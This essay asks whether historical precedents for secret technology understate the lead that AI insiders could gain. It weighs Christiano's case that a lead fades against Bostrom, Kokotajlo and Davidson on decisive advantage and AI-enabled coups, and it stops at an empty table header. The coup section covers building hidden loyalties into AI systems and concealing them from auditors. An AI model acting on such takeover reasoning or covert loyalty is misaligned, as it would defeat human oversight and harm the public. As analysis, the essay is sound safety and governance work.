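# Why historical secret-technology precedents may understate an insider AI advantage

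## What an insider AI advantage is, and how long past secrets kept their value

An insider AI advantage is the leverage that people inside an AI developer, or officials with the same access, gain from AI that others cannot use. Staff at the leading developers often use a new model for weeks or months before it goes on sale. Chinese silk makers, wartime codebreakers, the builders of the first atomic bombs and many firms with secret processes also held privileged technology. Rivals eventually caught up with most of them, and the time they took grew shorter over the twentieth century. Writers disagree about whether that record is a fair guide to AI. Some expect an AI lead to fade as earlier ones did, some think one could grow until nobody can challenge it, and others think the outcome depends on whether having a lead makes it easier to extend.

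### Who counts as an insider

Executives of an AI company are insiders because they decide who uses a new model and for what. Researchers are insiders because they work with the model directly, sometimes in a version without the safeguards the public version will have. Officials can get similar access through safety testing, a government contract or legal power over the company. Business partners with early access share some of the advantage, on terms the developer sets.

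Most of this access comes through internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before public release or without one. Staff go beyond testing the model and use it to write code and run experiments for their work. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before internal use of its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. The practice is older than that model. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model with gold-medal skill at competition mathematics that it planned to hold back for months.

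An insider AI advantage can involve two different gaps. The first is between the leader, meaning the project, firm or country with the most capable AI, and the follower, the nearest one behind it. The calendar lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The second gap is between the AI a company has and the AI the public can use, and the company controls it by choosing a release date. Staff at a follower can therefore have an insider advantage over the public but none over the leader. When the leader releases a model, its rivals can pay to use it without yet knowing how to build it.

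### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of 2026 so far is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and risks that accompanied the model, staff got an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. Anthropic held the review because signs during training pointed to a very capable model, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. In tests, the model autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

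Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but declined to put it on general sale. It gave access through *Project Glasswing*, a defensive security programme, to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

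That makes 15 weeks from first internal use to public release. Only Anthropic and its outside testers had the model for six of those weeks, and the partners also had it for the other nine.

In one respect the gap stayed open. Anthropic released its new model in two forms: Fable 5, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. The notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show the same restriction on the next version, Mythos 5.1. They also show that export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and that Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations only after the government approved. Some models may never be released, which would leave the gap between company and public open indefinitely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased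 AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies consider some models too powerful ever to release.

Anthropic put Mythos Preview to a protective use, so that case shows insider access more clearly than private gain. OpenAI provides evidence of the gain. *Living One Model Ahead*, a newsletter piece by Liberty (2026), quotes a 5 September post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Sottiaux called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before general release, and wrote that the team had brought some of its plans forward by six months. The claim calls for some caution because Sottiaux is a manager publicly praising the company's own product. But Sottiaux was in a position to know, and said directly that having a model early was worth more than having it at the same time as everyone else.

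### How fast secrets have spread

The usual figures for ordinary industry come from the economist Edwin Mansfield, who published data from 100 American firms in 1985. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew the details of how it worked within about a year. The one-year figure matters more here because it covers processes as well as products, and a process that a firm runs internally is the closest match in these data to internal deployment.

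Knowing how something works is not enough to be able to make it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) reports earlier work by Mansfield and two colleagues, who found that imitation cost two thirds as much as innovation and that patents raised the cost of imitation. The 2006 study itself tracked ideas through citations in the papers and patents of 200 American firms with large research budgets. When one firm's scientists cited another firm's papers, the most common lag was 3.3 years; for patents it was 4.8 years. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, presumably because a citation appears only after the citing team has completed and published its own research. When scientists cited papers from their own firm, the most common lag was 1.8 years. So even in published science, which nobody was keeping secret, people inside the firm had a head start of about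 a year and a half. Adams and colleagues attribute this to insiders not having to wait for journal publication.

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of competitors for 46 major product innovations. This interval averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986. The paper attributes the decline mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which eroded the first entrant's cost advantage, and partly to growing markets. This is good evidence that competitors have become faster, but the interval starts when a product goes on sale, and much of an AI insider's advantage comes before then. The data therefore doesn't show how long a firm can profit from something it never sells.

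In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom collected dates for technologies that governments badly wanted. The table gives the years and approximate gaps for six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
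| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The average gap is about 26 months, but no race was close to it. Three gaps were four months or less, and three were three years or more. The length of a gap also depends on what counts as catching up. For the fusion bomb, Bostrom's table lists a Soviet device in 1953, but the 36-month gap runs to the 1955 test of the first Soviet bomb that drew most of its power from fusion. Measuring to the 1953 device would cut the gap to about nine months. Catching up is even harder to define for AI models, since a model can be ahead at one task and behind at another.

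The most frequently cited precedent is the fission bomb. The United States first tested one on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and about six weeks. Much older secrets lasted far longer. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom judges that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, which falls inside that range. But six Cold War races are a small sample, and a forecaster who chose other precedents would start from different numbers.

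### How an edge ends

A technological lead can end when the secret leaks, or when rivals copy the technology, discover it independently or develop a counter-measure. The lead lasts until the first of these happens.

In a leak, the secret itself reaches a rival, as when an employee changes jobs or a spy copies a document. In one story of how the silk monopoly ended, a Japanese expedition around AD 300 captured silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls, and forced the girls to teach the craft. Bostrom retells the story but warns that it may be too good to be true. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so a thief who copied them would have the finished product and would only need to learn to run it.

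A rival without an inside source can study a product, or just learn that such a product is possible, and build its own. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, which had been the most expensive thing to find out. When a developer uses an AI system only internally, imitators have no product to examine, but they can still learn where to look from an announcement like the one of 7 April.

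In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, and kept them secret. Academic researchers found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978, so tighter security would not have extended the British lead. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions of this kind may be closer to AI than bombs and rockets are, because they need no new physical facilities. That comparison fits AI algorithms better than it fits the data centres where developers now train and run their models.

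A counter-measure can destroy a secret's value even if the holder still has the secret. Reading an enemy's cipher is useless once the enemy changes it, and Britain concealed its success against the German Enigma machine even from its Soviet ally. Project Glasswing works the same way against attackers who will one day have models like Mythos Preview, because once a partner repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it, however capable their model. But repairs take time. By June, the model was finding so many flaws that Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck.

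### What a precedent can understate

Nearly all the figures above measure how long a lead lasts. A lead's value also depends on how much the holder can do with it in that time and how much of the gain remains after rivals catch up. Even if a precedent correctly indicates how long an AI lead would last, it could be a poor guide to these other two factors.

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, which is long by the standard of Bostrom's table, but the United States made little use of it. Fissile material came from a slow and enormous industrial process, so bombs were few, and each needed a heavy aircraft to deliver it. The American government also held back. Bertrand Russell and other prominent intellectuals favoured threatening or launching a first strike to stop other countries from building the bomb, and there were proposals for a world authority with its own nuclear monopoly. Neither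 happened, and the United States came out of the four years without lasting control over who had nuclear weapons. The case is weak evidence that four years is too short for a monopoly to matter, because the United States had little to use and chose not to use most of it. But if governments and companies with a dangerous lead usually hold back, the American restraint is evidence of a general pattern and not peculiar to the bomb.

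The most obvious difference between AI and the bomb is how quickly an invention becomes a stockpile. Once a model is trained, its developer can run as many copies as it has chips for. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Liberty puts the number of agents working at once at around 10,000. An organisation that can do this during a six-month lead is in a different position from one that spends those months building its first dozen units, although a table of lags would list both leads as six months.

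Writers who think the precedents understate an AI lead give four reasons. On duration, they argue that a model can help build its successor, so a private lead might renew itself faster than rivals close it. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* indicates the scale of such help, reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation in mid-August 2026. Two reasons concern use. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that as progress speeds up, the same gap in calendar time will mean a much larger gap in capability. One model can also be strong in many fields at once, and Anthropic describes the security skills of Mythos Preview as a direct result of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The last reason concerns who can turn a lead into lasting results. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence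 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so. AI might do the work for which such a group once needed thousands of willing people.

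## The case that an AI lead will fade like earlier ones

The best-known argument that AI will follow the older pattern comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He first made it in 2014, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Christiano answered that new technologies don't usually give small groups such an advantage, but spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. He argued that anyone who expects AI to be different therefore has to explain "why AI is an unusual technology".

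Christiano developed the argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and in online debates in 2019. It may no longer be Christiano's whole view. In November, Patel (2026) mentioned in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Christiano had just explained on the same podcast why extreme superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could come soon. The argument still matters because most doubts about a lasting AI lead draw on some part of it.

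### Followers with nearly the same AI

A poor version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. Christiano adds that a somewhat worse AI would have almost as large an effect as a better one. If both claims are right, then by the time the leader has a very capable system, others will have slightly weaker ones that have already changed the economy, and the world will never jump from having no powerful AI to having a single overwhelming one.

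Christiano calls this slow takeoff, meaning that world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Even doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes the 2018 essay's claim that in a slow takeoff, "other actors will already have nearly-as-good-AGI". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) In the wiki's reconstruction of the argument, the lead fades because rivals with almost equal AI can resist the leader fairly well and soon reach the level the leader had when the contest began, although the leader is further on by then.

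Continuous progress reduces the advantage a lead gives without shortening the lead in calendar time, but only while progress is slow relative to the lag. A leader one year ahead has a 19 percent advantage if growth is 19 percent a year, but has twice what the follower has if progress doubles every year.

This argument doesn't assume that AI is weak. Christiano accepted that even a crude AGI would almost certainly give its owner a decisive advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018, where nobody had anything comparable. The argument is that rivals' own AI would prevent that outcome.

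The objection that Christiano rated highest is that humans are biologically close to chimpanzees yet vastly more powerful, so a small step in AI design might also make an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every model useful, so the AI one step short of AGI would be nothing like a chimpanzee. That seems right about developers' incentives, but as Issawiki notes, AGI could still be much better than the narrower systems before it.

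Christiano similarly argues that someone will build an AI that improves itself slowly before anyone builds one that improves itself quickly. KatjaGrace made a related point about Bostrom's "crossover", the moment when an AI system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Before the crossover, most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

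Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to continuous technological progress. Before the first atomic bomb, no country had a slightly worse version that was nearly as destructive. If AI progress is continuous, the American atomic monopoly, the most frequently cited precedent, would overstate the value of an AI lead, because other countries had nothing like the bomb.

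### One project against the rest of the world

A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its small size. Christiano estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

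A commenter objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the whole economy, since overpowering the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold gain was already a generous figure. It would make the team's work equivalent to $10 trillion of ordinary spending, still a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would make it equivalent to $1 trillion, less than the world spends on its militaries.

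The budget is the most outdated part of this calculation. The leading AI developers now spend many billions of dollars a year, so the gain they need is proportionally smaller. A project that spends $100 billion would need a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion, and a 10-fold gain to reach $1 trillion. But the gain has to be over what everyone else can do at the time, and everyone else now has good AI too. A company whose researchers become ten times as productive has gained little on a rival whose researchers become eight times as productive.

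Christiano also thought a small group would rarely want to keep its technology to itself. A technology is more useful the more widely people use it, so the owner usually sells or leases it. In wartime a sale might strengthen the enemy, but allies still have reason to share, and Christiano expected them to until at most a handful of factions remained. In the 2019 debates Christiano added that an AI project needs chips, energy and other firms' private inventions, and gets them by trading. A project that refused to sell its technology would have less money to buy these and would fall behind projects that sold theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that a leader could use everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret.

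Sales also divide control over AI. KatjaGrace points out that all the copies of an AI system could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people would control different copies. Events in 2026 partly fit this reasoning. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, but within months it was selling a model of the same class. However, a developer can sell access to a model without explaining how it works, and its staff can use a better model than the one it sells.

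The same commenter suggested that a project able to steal resources faster than the world economy grows could eventually own most of that economy. Christiano replied that this would require the project to be better at theft than everyone else. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which also takes large investments in people and equipment. He therefore considered it much more likely that a dominant firm would "find many of its productive assets confiscated by force" than that it would rob the world without serious consequences.

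Governments have that kind of power over AI companies, as the American export controls on Mythos 5 showed. But confiscation only transfers the lead. The officials who take over a model become the insiders, and they already have the police and the army. Christiano's argument is therefore much less reassuring about a state that seizes an ambitious company than about the company itself.

### What Christiano concedes

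Christiano did not extend the argument to the largest states, agreeing in 2019 that a major world power might well pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano also expected such leads to develop over shorter periods as progress sped up. A major power differs from a company mostly in starting size. A country with an eighth of world output has to double three times to match world output, while a project with one hundred-thousandth has to double about 17 times.

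Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis in 2025, doubts that even a state could turn a large lead into control. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. The inhabitants of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age tools and have met many attempts at contact with violence. These cases are good evidence that a restrained power can't easily impose its values on people who resist, but weaker evidence about one without such restraint. They also concern foreign populations, whereas an AI insider might want only to control a company or government from within.

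Christiano's other main concession is that AI research capacity might go from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could then find itself with 90 percent. That is a 9,000-fold rise, close to the 10,000-fold gain that Christiano had called unlikely, and the company wouldn't have to become any more productive to get it. The change would have to be both fast and unexpected to matter much, because otherwise others would buy into the same resource. Christiano thought this was not too likely, and that clearer communication could make it less likely. Governments and investors already compete for AI chips and talent, so a complete surprise is harder to imagine than it was in 2014, though they could still underestimate how much AI research capacity will be worth.

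Christiano also conceded that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because the world was completely unprepared, but would have been surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked close. In 2026 there was some evidence that the world was still unprepared in computer security, since Mythos Preview found serious flaws faster than people could repair them.

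All these exceptions depend on speed. Christiano said in 2014 that AI did not look exceptional "short of rapid changes". Much of the disagreement is therefore about the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays fixed. In Patel's November interview, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put that chance at perhaps 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. He named this as his main disagreement with Christiano and with Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50 percent. On this point Erdil is now closer than Christiano to the view that a lead will fade.

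### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect no sudden transfer of power in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they do expect it to transform society. But they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each has its own speed limit, and they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

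Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed. Many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, in laws, institutions and other people's habits, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example of an institution that is slow to change is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also distinguish having access to a tool from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. That figure is from 2025 and is a poor guide to use today, but it shows how far use can lag behind access.

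Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about society as a whole, but their argument also applies to insiders. If institutions need decades to absorb AI, and followers need a year or less to catch up, as Anthropic's forecast for models like Mythos Preview implies, the leader's monopoly will end before most of AI's value exists.

Impressive new models don't refute this. The guide says its forecast of slow effects never depended on AI progress stalling and should hold even if a breakthrough were announced the next day. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. The guide also judged that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. That judgement has aged badly, since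 by August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was logging more agent-workdays than human ones. The guide did acknowledge in a footnote that its thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind.

This case draws on the idea in the title of *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an Ezra Klein Show interview with Narayanan. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) supports it by arguing that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, which is absurd. Power also comes from holding an office that others obey. This makes a lone researcher with a secret model look less dangerous, but not a chief executive or a head of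 government, who would have both the model and the office.

Slow adoption also constrains some uses of AI much more than others. A new drug needs trials and regulatory approval, and a legal service needs courts and clients to accept it. But an attack on a computer network doesn't require the victim to adopt anything, and a developer doesn't need society's cooperation to use AI in its own research. Narayanan observes that the pressure to adapt reached software engineers and AI researchers first, and these are the people who work inside AI companies. The argument from slow adoption is therefore strong for broad economic power but weak for what insiders could do on their own.

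### The premises

If every important use of AI had to wait for slow institutions, that alone would be enough to make a private lead fade. Because some uses don't, the case rests on five premises:

1. Progress is continuous enough, and the follower close enough behind, that the follower's AI is always nearly as useful as the leader's. This has to hold even when AI does most AI research.
2. The leader has only a small share of the resources that decide the outcome, and no sudden change makes its own resources far more valuable.
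3. A leader that keeps its best AI private loses more in revenue, chips and other firms' inventions than it gains from secrecy.
4. Governments or rivals notice a dangerous lead in time to stop it, and a government that takes control of the AI doesn't use it to dominate others.
5. Most of the power AI can give depends on institutions that the leader doesn't control, and they take longer to adopt AI than followers take to catch up.

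## The case that an AI lead could become decisive

In 2014, Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that an AI lead could be decisive. He thought AI might start to improve so quickly that a follower only a few months behind would have no chance. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lead of months might be enough for conquest even if progress stays continuous, as Christiano expects. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a smaller goal, the takeover of one government by a few people with better AI than anyone around them.

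### Why one project might finish first

Bostrom describes the rate at which an AI system's intelligence grows as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the AI supplies most of it (the crossover), each improvement also adds to the effort available for the next one.

In one of Bostrom's illustrations, human effort is a constant, c, and the system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence, I. Before the crossover, intelligence grows at the rate c × I, and Bostrom chooses c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, the rate becomes (c + I) × I. After the crossover, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

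Under the same formula, a follower that stays exactly six months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 26 percent more capable than the follower. When the leader is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, the follower has reached less than four times the crossover level, so the leader is about 260 times as capable as the follower.

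That result depends on AI becoming easier to improve as it gets smarter. If the difficulty stays constant, Bostrom's equation gives exponential growth once the AI does all the work of improving itself, and a six-month lead settles into a fixed ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. If the difficulty rises fast enough, growth slows and the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knew how the difficulty would change around the human level. He thought a takeoff was more likely to take months or less than decades, but he didn't rule out decades.

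Rival projects are usually months or years apart, as they were in the Cold War races Bostrom examines. So if the transition from human-level AI to strong superintelligence (well beyond the combined ability of human civilisation) takes weeks or less, the first project will almost certainly complete it before any other starts it. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably be close together throughout.

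In one of Bostrom's examples, the leading project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A follower that starts six months later doesn't reach the crossover until three months after the leader has reached strong superintelligence.

This example weakens a common objection. The post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that systems like today's language models would need months to years to become strongly superintelligent. Several projects might then take off together, which would make a decisive lead less likely. That seems right, but one project could still gain a decisive lead if most of the growth comes in the last few months. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself give either country supremacy, because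 supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, but a small gap could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research.

Bostrom accepted that followers copy leaders, which usually holds a leader back. But he thought copying might become harder as the gap widened, just as a cyclist who drops too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. The leader's discoveries might work only on technology that the follower doesn't have yet. In the discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, one reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might have different hardware, or might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. These problems would delay the rival by weeks or months, which matters only if the takeoff is very fast.

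Bostrom worried most about a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals. He expected human organisations to be more hesitant, because people dislike large gambles, follow rules and can't be sure what a takeover would lead to. For example, a state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. So his argument gives more reason to think insiders could gain overwhelming power than to think they would use it. He also distinguished the people who build a technology from those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the military and the government decided what to do with the bomb.

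### Turning months into decades

Kokotajlo drops the idea of an abrupt jump. He starts from Christiano's expectation that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster" and argues that there is still at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. The argument has four premises:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
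2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (under four months) is worth as much as 30 years were then.
3. Leaks and successful spying will increase only a little.
4. The pressure on AI projects to earn money will not rise in step with progress either, so a leader could live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years while it keeps its discoveries private.

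Kokotajlo compares countries using the Elo ratings from chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time. He puts the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. His evidence is mainly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and planes in a dogfight against others 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition in how many they could shoot down.

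A critic replied that the German army would lose its supply system on arrival in 1910. Germany went to war in 1939 without enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish conquering western Europe. Tsarist Russia couldn't have sold it the goods that the Soviet Union supplied until 1941, and the factories of 1910 couldn't have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the tanks would have advanced quickly and then run out of petrol. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have captured western Europe's industry first, or reorganised its own economy within a year or two, but conceded that the critic might be right.

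The critic's argument is stronger. Germany might still have won if it had a few years to rebuild, since its engineers knew how to make things that nobody else in 1910 could. But the conquest would have been slower and less certain than the first premise suggests. The naval examples have a similar weakness, because any country with good shipyards could start building the new type of ship once it appeared.

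An AI leader could have the same problem. It might have designs for weapons decades ahead of their time but only present-day factories and power stations to build them with. If research runs 100 times faster but construction doesn't, a four-month lead is worth less than 30 years for anything that has to be manufactured. The lead comes closer to being worth 30 years in hacking, persuasion and planning, which need little beyond computers the leader already has.

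The argument also depends heavily on how much AI speeds up progress. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and progress must be at least 60 times as fast for it to be worth 30. Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A lead of that length would need a speed-up of 30 to 60 times to be worth 30 years, or more if the nearest follower is closer than that. Kokotajlo later wrote that the original argument contained a big mistake, so these figures are best read as a rough guide to how much acceleration his kind of argument needs.

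### Why a company can keep secrets that a country can't

Christiano objected that one project can't innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that it doesn't have to, because in his simple model every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own private ones. The project that has hoarded the most discoveries therefore has the most to work with, even if everyone else together discovers far more.

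The model shows who is ahead but gives little indication of how far. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, while the leader makes 10 private discoveries and the follower makes 8. After three years the leader can use 330 discoveries and the follower 324. The gap is growing but is still less than 2 percent. It becomes decisive only if a large share of the important discoveries are private, or if each discovery speeds up the next. Kokotajlo left the second effect out of the model and noted that including it would make the gap grow much faster.

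Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws during the Industrial Revolution to keep its new technology at home, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials. He attributes the failure to the size of what England was trying to protect. A secret can escape from any of the thousands of firms and workshops in a national economy, while an AI project is a single organisation. The project also needs to keep its secrets for months or a few years, whereas England would have needed to keep its own for 30 years. Even spies don't remove a lead at once, since the Soviet Union had them inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

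This seems right about the number of places a secret can leak from. But it assumes that the leader can pay its bills without selling its best technology. Kokotajlo's example in 2019 was DeepMind, which was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. A hoarder might also earn money from the secret itself. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that whoever first knows that a market-moving technology is feasible can profit by trading on that knowledge, even if the exclusive period is brief. Governments can raise money more easily. Kokotajlo suggested, in the debate that followed his post, that a state could tax a fast-growing AI economy and spend the revenue on its own secret project.

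### Capturing one government

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They argue that a few company executives or officials could gain exclusive access to such AI, because there might be fewer leading projects and fewer people with access within each one.

Rising costs could reduce the number of leading AI projects, since the cost of developing a leading model had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A government might also merge the national effort into one project for security reasons. A project could also pull ahead through self-improvement. Davidson put the chance at 40 percent that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would deliver as much progress as the previous three years, about nine times the recent pace. A project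 that got far enough ahead could buy more chips, sabotage its competitors or lobby for restrictions on them.

Davidson and colleagues also list evidence against this trend. In one dataset of the most expensive models, only four groups appear between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty after that. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold a year, so poorer groups could often match a leading model one to a few years later. Thieves might also copy a model outright. Davidson and colleagues judge this evidence weaker overall, but it is strong enough that a single leading project is far from certain.

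The argument about access within a project doesn't require a single leader. Many researchers now need the best model to do their jobs. Once AI can do the research, executives could replace those researchers and keep the model for themselves. Companies will probably restrict dangerous abilities even among staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption in the name of productivity, and a head of state could cite national security. Senior people also influence who gets computing power, which can matter as much as access to a better model. OpenAI's o1 went from about 20 to about 80 percent on a mathematics competition when it had more computing power to answer with.

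Taking over one country from within requires much less than conquering the world. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that anyone trying to conquer the world has to prevent nuclear retaliation. Someone who captures a nuclear-armed government instead acquires its arsenal. A coup also doesn't require beating the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

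In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson explains how a small part of a military force can carry out a coup. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he says that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by taking over a radio station and announcing victory. The coup can succeed if 10 percent of the force obeys the plotters and the other 90 percent does nothing.

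The gap that matters here is between the insiders and the rest of their own society. A company could be level with its closest competitor and still have much better AI than the legislators, judges and officials who are supposed to restrain it. At the pace Davidson estimates, a 15-week delay like the one for Mythos Preview would amount to more than two and a half years of progress at recent rates.

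The coup record is weaker evidence for rich democracies, where coups are rare and soldiers expect one another to obey the law. Davidson also told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thought its most obvious use would be to get AI systems loyal to the plotters into the army and the government. Otherwise the plotters might need automated factories to build a private force of drones, and success would again depend on what a leader can manufacture in time.

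A company and a head of state would face different obstacles. The company has exclusive access to its own AI by default, but it would have to hide any loyalty it built into systems it supplied to others, and an auditor might discover that loyalty years later. A head of state would have to interfere with a company's work to get exclusive access, but could argue publicly that government AI should obey the elected leader.

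Much also depends on the AI's political skill. Studies of AI persuasion impressed Davidson in 2025, but he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, because it is harder to give an AI quick feedback on whether a political plan worked.

Davidson and colleagues think that people who took power by coup in the state with the most advanced AI could go on to dominate other states. They would then reach Bostrom's outcome through a much easier first step.

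### What each argument needs

The three arguments give different weight to self-improvement, breadth (one model's strength in many fields), the small number of accomplices needed, and compounding (having a lead makes it easier to extend).

| | Self-improvement | Breadth | Few accomplices | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
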